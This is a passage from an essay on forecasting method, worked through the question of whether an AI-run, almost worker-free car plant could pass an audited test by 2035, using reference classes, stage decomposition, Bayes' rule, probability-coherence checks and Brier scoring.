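4. Check that the estimates for the looser, main and stricter versions fit together.

The probabilities in the worked example are rough judgements that show the method, and anyone who disagrees with one can replace it.

### Driverless taxis in ten cities

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He gave the event a 60% chance that April, but his estimate had fallen below 50% by 2018, and he lost the bet in July 2023. The first service that might have met his standard had started in Phoenix in 2022.

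Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on February 24, 2026, which brought it to ten metropolitan markets, according to the Associated Press (2026). Christiano had thought this likely within about seven years, but it took ten. When he lost the bets, he guessed that reaching ten of the country's 50 largest cities would take another two and a half years, which was very nearly right.

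Whether it was exactly right depends on how one counts. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) counts metro areas, not cities, and says that only invited riders could use the service at first. Orlando also isn't one of the 50 largest cities. The count was still unclear in September, when Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gives a new total of 14 cities, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives 13 metropolitan areas.

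Christiano thinks he should have said 30% to 40% on the same evidence. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the field, and the three people he spoke to who worked on self-driving cars thought even 50% was crazy. He learned that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than it looks from outside. But he doesn't expect reliability to hold back every use of AI as much as it held back driving. A driver makes a long series of snap decisions, whereas a software engineer can test the work before anyone uses it. A car plant is somewhere in between. A robot can't undo a scratch on a door, but the plant can stop the line safely and inspect every car before selling it.

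The factory milestone is easier than Christiano's bet in one way, because it needs only one plant. If he had bet on one city, he would probably have won. The milestone is harder in other ways. Waymo's remote agents work about 4% as many hours as human drivers would, by the rough estimate given earlier, so today's robotaxis would fail a 1% limit. The milestone also limits costs, whereas a count of cities doesn't reveal inefficiencies such as empty miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 but drove nearly half of its miles there without a passenger.

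### Earlier attempts to automate car assembly

A closer reference class is carmakers' attempts to remove most people from assembly. General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars modernising its plants in the 1980s, and at its new Hamtramck plant in Detroit, paint robots sometimes sprayed one another instead of the cars. In 2018 Tesla tried to automate much of the assembly of its Model 3, missed its production targets and tore out some of the equipment, including a network of conveyor belts. Elon Musk called the excessive automation a mistake. The attempts at Volkswagen's Hall 54 and Toyota's Tahara plant also failed, so this class contains four well-known attempts and no successes.

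Four failures don't show that the chance of success is zero. Laplace's rule of succession gives a cautious estimate. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

which here is 1/6, or about 17%. Suppose two more carmakers make a serious attempt before 2035. The first fails with probability 5/6. If it does, the estimate for the second drops to 1/7, so the second fails with probability 6/7. The chance that both fail is 5/6 × 6/7 = 5/7, which leaves about a 29% chance that at least one succeeds.

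The 29% estimate is very rough. None of the four companies had anything like today's AI, which suggests that it is too low. But "success" means only that the automation works well enough to keep, while the milestone also requires a limit on human labour, a changeover and an audit. If half of the successes would also meet those conditions, the estimate falls to about 14%. The assumption of two serious attempts is also a guess. A reasonable starting point is therefore roughly 10% to 15%.

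### Splitting the event into five steps

For a plant to meet the milestone, AI has to be able to manage a plant, robots have to be good enough, an owner has to be willing, the law has to allow it, and the plant has to pass an audited test.

The first of these is probably the most likely, since it mostly requires planning, memory and judgement, and AI has been improving quickly at all three.

Robots are harder to judge, but their number shouldn't be the problem. The staffed plant in the running example uses 900,000 hours of labour in three months. A robot that works 20 hours a day at half a person's speed does the equivalent of 900 hours in 90 days, so the plant would need about 1,000 robots, or 2,000 if half of them were always being repaired or charged. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, by Denain and Rivière (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made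 about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, so 2,000 would be an eighth of that year's production.

The quality of the robots matters far more. Denain and Rivière note that most buyers today want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't do much useful work. They don't predict when this will change, but they think that if demand surged hugely at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and its joints. The current supply would be enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, and very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Fitting a wiring harness may well require such hands, although Denain and Rivière point out that better software has often made up for simple grippers.

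The robots also have to be ready well before 2035. The 90-day test must start by early October of that year, and the company would probably want a year of practice in the finished plant. Denain and Rivière think a company with unlimited money could build a new factory in six to nine months in China but would usually need two years or more elsewhere. A Western company would therefore have to commit to building by about late 2032, and a Chinese company by early 2034. Converting an existing plant is faster. Ford, for example, retooled its Louisville plant for electric cars in eight to ten months.

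It is seriously doubtful that an owner would want to remove the last few workers, because doing so saves little money. Gartner predicts fully automated assembly by 2030, but in the same announcement it predicts that only 5% of carmakers will still be strongly increasing their investment in AI by 2029, down from over 95%. It expects most of them to be disappointed after a period of "AI euphoria". But the milestone requires only one willing owner, and for a carmaker that also sells robots, such as Hyundai, Tesla or Xiaomi, the factory would be an excellent advertisement.

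The test is a bigger obstacle than the law, because a plant that runs well most of the time could still fail on a changeover or a dangerous defect. Any legal requirement to have people on site matters less, since a 1% budget allows for some.

All of these depend on how fast robotics improves, so the example has two scenarios. In the fast one, by the end of 2031 a robot can learn most assembly jobs within a few days. In the slow one, robots still can't do this by then. Each scenario starts with a 50% chance.

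| Step | Fast scenario | Slow scenario | Average | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can manage the plant | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Robots are good enough in time | 70% | 10% | 40% | 45% |
| An owner is willing | 50% | 20% | 35% | 47% |
| The law allows it | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The plant passes an audited test | 70% | 30% | 50% | 68% |
| All five | 20.9% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 10.7% |

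The correct probability is 10.7%, the average of 20.9% and 0.4%. Multiplying the five averages gives 5.2%, about half as much, because it wrongly treats the steps as independent. If the robots turn out to be good enough, the world is probably in the fast scenario, where an owner is more likely to be willing. Once the first four steps have happened, the probability of being in the fast scenario has risen from 50% to 96%. The last column accounts for this by giving the probability of each step if the earlier ones have happened.

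### The 0.4% estimate and the replies to it

A 2023 paper on transformative AGI (roughly, AGI cheap and widespread enough to transform the economy) shows how small the result can get when the probabilities of many steps are multiplied. The paper split the arrival of transformative AGI by 2043 into ten steps. Five required better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computing, good robots, and far more chips and power, and the other five required avoiding disasters or delays such as war, regulation and pandemics.

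- The five achievements: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 ≈ 1%
- No derailment: 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 38%
- Both: about 0.4%

No single step looks absurdly unlikely. Ten steps with a probability of 58% each would give about the same result.

Critics called this an example of the "multiple stage fallacy", in which a forecaster gets too low a number by multiplying the probabilities of many stages. The writers replied that the multiplication was valid because they had estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. The arithmetic is correct on that assumption, but the two sides disagreed about whether the writers had really imagined a world in which the earlier steps had happened.

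To account for the risk of war, the paper's estimate relied heavily on a possible conflict over Taiwan, where companies make most of the world's advanced chips. One critic argued that Taiwan would matter much less if the world had already expanded chip production massively. One of the writers called this a great criticism and conceded that they might have assumed a distribution of production too close to today's.

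The same critic noted that the paper included surprises that would slow progress but none that would speed it up, such as a race between countries or a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI. If three such surprises each have a 5% chance, the estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%, and even at 1% each it rises to about 3%. The writer agreed that including them gives much higher estimates.

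Another critic objected that strength in one step can make up for weakness in another. If five quantities vary independently, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their total is above average is 1 in 2. Similarly, AGI might arrive with mediocre computers and excellent algorithms, yet the paper seemed to require a minimum level of each.

All of these objections apply to a car factory. In Cotra and Lee, Lee gives an example of one thing making up for another. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. A carmaker could likewise redesign the wiring harness, so the standard for a "good enough" robot isn't fixed. Unexpected routes matter less here than in the 2023 paper because the estimate is already higher. A 2% chance that something nobody thought of leads to a pass would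 raise the estimate from 10.7% to about 12.5%.

Some forecasters still defend splitting an event into stages, and good forecasters do it routinely. It makes people notice obstacles that a single overall guess might leave out, such as the need for a willing owner. The best protection against the fallacy is probably to estimate the total a second way. Here the reference class gave 10% to 15%, so a result of 0.4% from the stages would have been a reason to look for a mistake.

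### What other forecasters expect

Several people have published forecasts about similar events, but none of them is about quite the same thing.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Easier than the factory milestone because | Harder because |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | A carmaker with fully automated vehicle assembly by 2030 | It covers only assembly, and many support staff could remain | The deadline is five years earlier |
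| Fabio Hölscher, Warburg Research | A robot-only car factory in China by 2030 is "not unrealistic" | It has no stated limit on support staff | The deadline is five years earlier |
| Ajeya Cotra | Self-sufficient AI more likely than not within 10 years | No carmaker has to volunteer for a test | It needs mines, power stations and chip plants, and no people at all |
| Timothy B. Lee | Less than 10% within 20 years, median 50 years | The same | The same |
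| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | Full automation, median 2040 | It needs no audit | It covers far more than one kind of work |

The two analysts sound the most optimistic about cars. Mulach (2026), in *Robot-only car factories could be here by 2030*, reports that Gartner's Pedro Pacheco expects the first fully automated line in the United States or China, because carmakers there are already changing how they build cars and are more interested in humanoid robots. Gartner adds that 12 of the 25 largest carmakers are testing advanced robotics. But these tests are weak evidence of full automation, especially when automating the work on harnesses and interiors is still an unsolved problem. Pacheco also suggests that assembly workers could move to maintenance, logistics, material handling or inspection, where their hours would still count against the 1% limit. Hölscher's "not unrealistic" could mean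 almost any probability from 10% to 60%, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, and AI to get much better at learning unfamiliar jobs by reading textbooks and experimenting. She also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without ordinary robots, if superintelligent systems invented tiny, partly biological machines. In that case the milestone might never happen, however capable AI became. But if AI becomes self-sufficient with ordinary robots, it will be able to run every mine and chip plant, and surely a car factory too. Anyone who agrees with her should therefore think it more likely than not that AI *could* run a car factory by about 2036.

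Lee's main reasons apply less to a single plant. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots that could replace people everywhere. A car plant needs only a couple of thousand, all in one place. His doubts about robots' hands and reliability still apply. He expects people to keep 1% to 5% of many jobs, which would fit within the looser version's 10% limit, but only the bottom of that range would meet the main version's 1% limit.

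Erdil's estimates come from a November 2026 discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI systems will improve AI research so quickly that they produce extreme superintelligence, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They differ mainly over the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of computers and data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this idea is too weak to justify confidence. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as slow learning will then disappear fairly quickly. If he is right, robots may get good software years before 2035, although a carmaker would still have to build the plant.

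Most of this disagreement is about how likely the fast scenario is. Someone who agrees with Cotra might give it 85%, and someone who agrees with Lee 10%. If both accept the other numbers in the example, they get about 18% and 2% for the main version. The higher estimate is still well below 50% because, even in the fast scenario, a willing owner and a successful audit are far from certain.

### Adjusting for current evidence

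Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious, unlike Christiano's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with what happened over the following 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off".

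Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that things they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. This range may not apply to robots. If it did, Hyundai's plan for robots to assemble components by 2030 could slip to the late 2030s, which would be too late for the milestone.

But most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right. A car plant depends both on its AI manager, which may improve as fast as the mathematics scores did, and on robots, contracts and buildings, which change at the pace of the economy.

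Bayes' rule can turn this into an adjustment. Suppose the recent progress in software is twice as likely in the fast scenario as in the slow one. Suppose the state of the factory trials, where robots still mostly fetch and load parts, is only 0.6 times as likely in the fast scenario as in the slow one. The odds of the fast scenario then go from 1 to 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is a probability of about 55%. This raises the estimate for the main version from 10.7% to 11.6%, or about 12%. The earlier Bayes' rule example gave 17.5%, but its figures were invented only to show how the rule works.

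A forecaster should not count the same news twice. Someone who chose 50% for the fast scenario after reading about AI's results in mathematics has already taken those results into account.

Future evidence could move the estimate much further. In Cotra and Lee, Cotra wants to see how quickly robotic hands improve and how many humanoids companies make. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two years, she would push her dates back. Lee would watch the cost of humanoids and how easy they are to repair. A rapid increase in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would persuade him he was too pessimistic. He sees humanoids as a "canary in the coal mine", because if companies keep buying specialised robots instead, people will probably still be doing the last 1% of the work. That inference is less clear for a car plant, since specialised robots could do nearly everything in a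 building designed for them.

### Checking the graded versions and the dates

The same method gives estimates for the other two versions.

| Version | Fast scenario (55%) | Slow scenario (45%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 44% | 5% | 26% |
| Main | 21% | 0.4% | 12% |
| Stricter | 3% | Almost 0% | 2% |

Because the versions are nested, a forecaster must not give a stricter version a higher probability than a looser one. Suppose they give the main version 12% but the stricter one 15%, perhaps because they find a completely empty factory easier to picture. They should then be willing to buy a bet for $15 that pays $100 if a plant passes the stricter version, and to sell a bet for $12 that pays $100 if a plant passes the main version. With both bets, they lose money in every case. They lose $3 if no plant passes or if one passes both versions, and $103 if a plant passes only the main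 version.

A simple way to avoid this is to give probabilities for four outcomes that can't overlap:

- No plant passes any version: 74%
- The best plant passes only the looser version: 14%
- The best plant passes the main version but not the stricter one: 10%
- A plant passes the stricter version: 2%

These probabilities have to add up to 100%. The forecaster can also check whether each one seems sensible by itself. In this example, if a plant passes the looser version by the deadline, there is a 46% chance that some plant also passes the main version by then. Someone who thinks the step from 10% to 1% of normal labour is very hard should lower both that number and the estimate for the main version.

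A forecaster can ask the same question with several deadlines, and the probability must not fall as the deadline gets later.

| Test ends by the end of | Looser | Main | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2035 | 26% | 12% | 2% |
| 2040 | 45% | 30% | 9% |
| 2050 | 60% | 50% | 25% |

The 2035 row comes from the calculation above, and the others are rougher guesses. The 2030 row is low because a company would have to start building very soon, with robots that can't yet do the work. The median date for the main version is 2050, but AI may be able to run a car plant well before then. Carmakers might automate their plants in the 2030s and see no reason to invite auditors, and by the time such plants are ordinary, perhaps nobody will care about the test. To date the capability alone, a forecaster can leave out the steps about the owner and the audit, which will give a much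 earlier answer.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Christiano's 60% for robotaxis scored 0.6² = 0.36, since the answer was no. A forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01. That looks far better, but Christiano thinks that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The Brier score supports him if the evidence in 2016 really justified 35%, the middle of his revised range. The average score to expect from each forecast would then have been:

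- 60%: 0.35 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.65 × 0.6² = 0.29
- 10%: 0.35 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.65 × 0.1² = 0.29
- 35%: 0.35 × (1 − 0.35)² + 0.65 × 0.35² ≈ 0.23

Forecasts of 60% and 10% are both 25 points from 35%, so they do equally badly on average. Forecasters do best when they report what they actually believe. But the 10% forecaster would have looked very good in July 2023, so one result is weak evidence of who is good at forecasting.

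The factory milestone has the same problem. If no plant passes by 2035, the forecasters who said 2% and 18% will score 0.0004 and 0.03, both of which look excellent. Scoring all three versions of the milestone helps less than it seems to, because all three will resolve no if no company runs a test.

It would help more to add questions that resolve sooner, such as whether a company will register a test by 2030 or whether a robot will fit a complete wiring harness on a working line by 2029. Some useful predictions already exist. In Patel, Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Forecasters can check this prediction eight years before the factory question closes.
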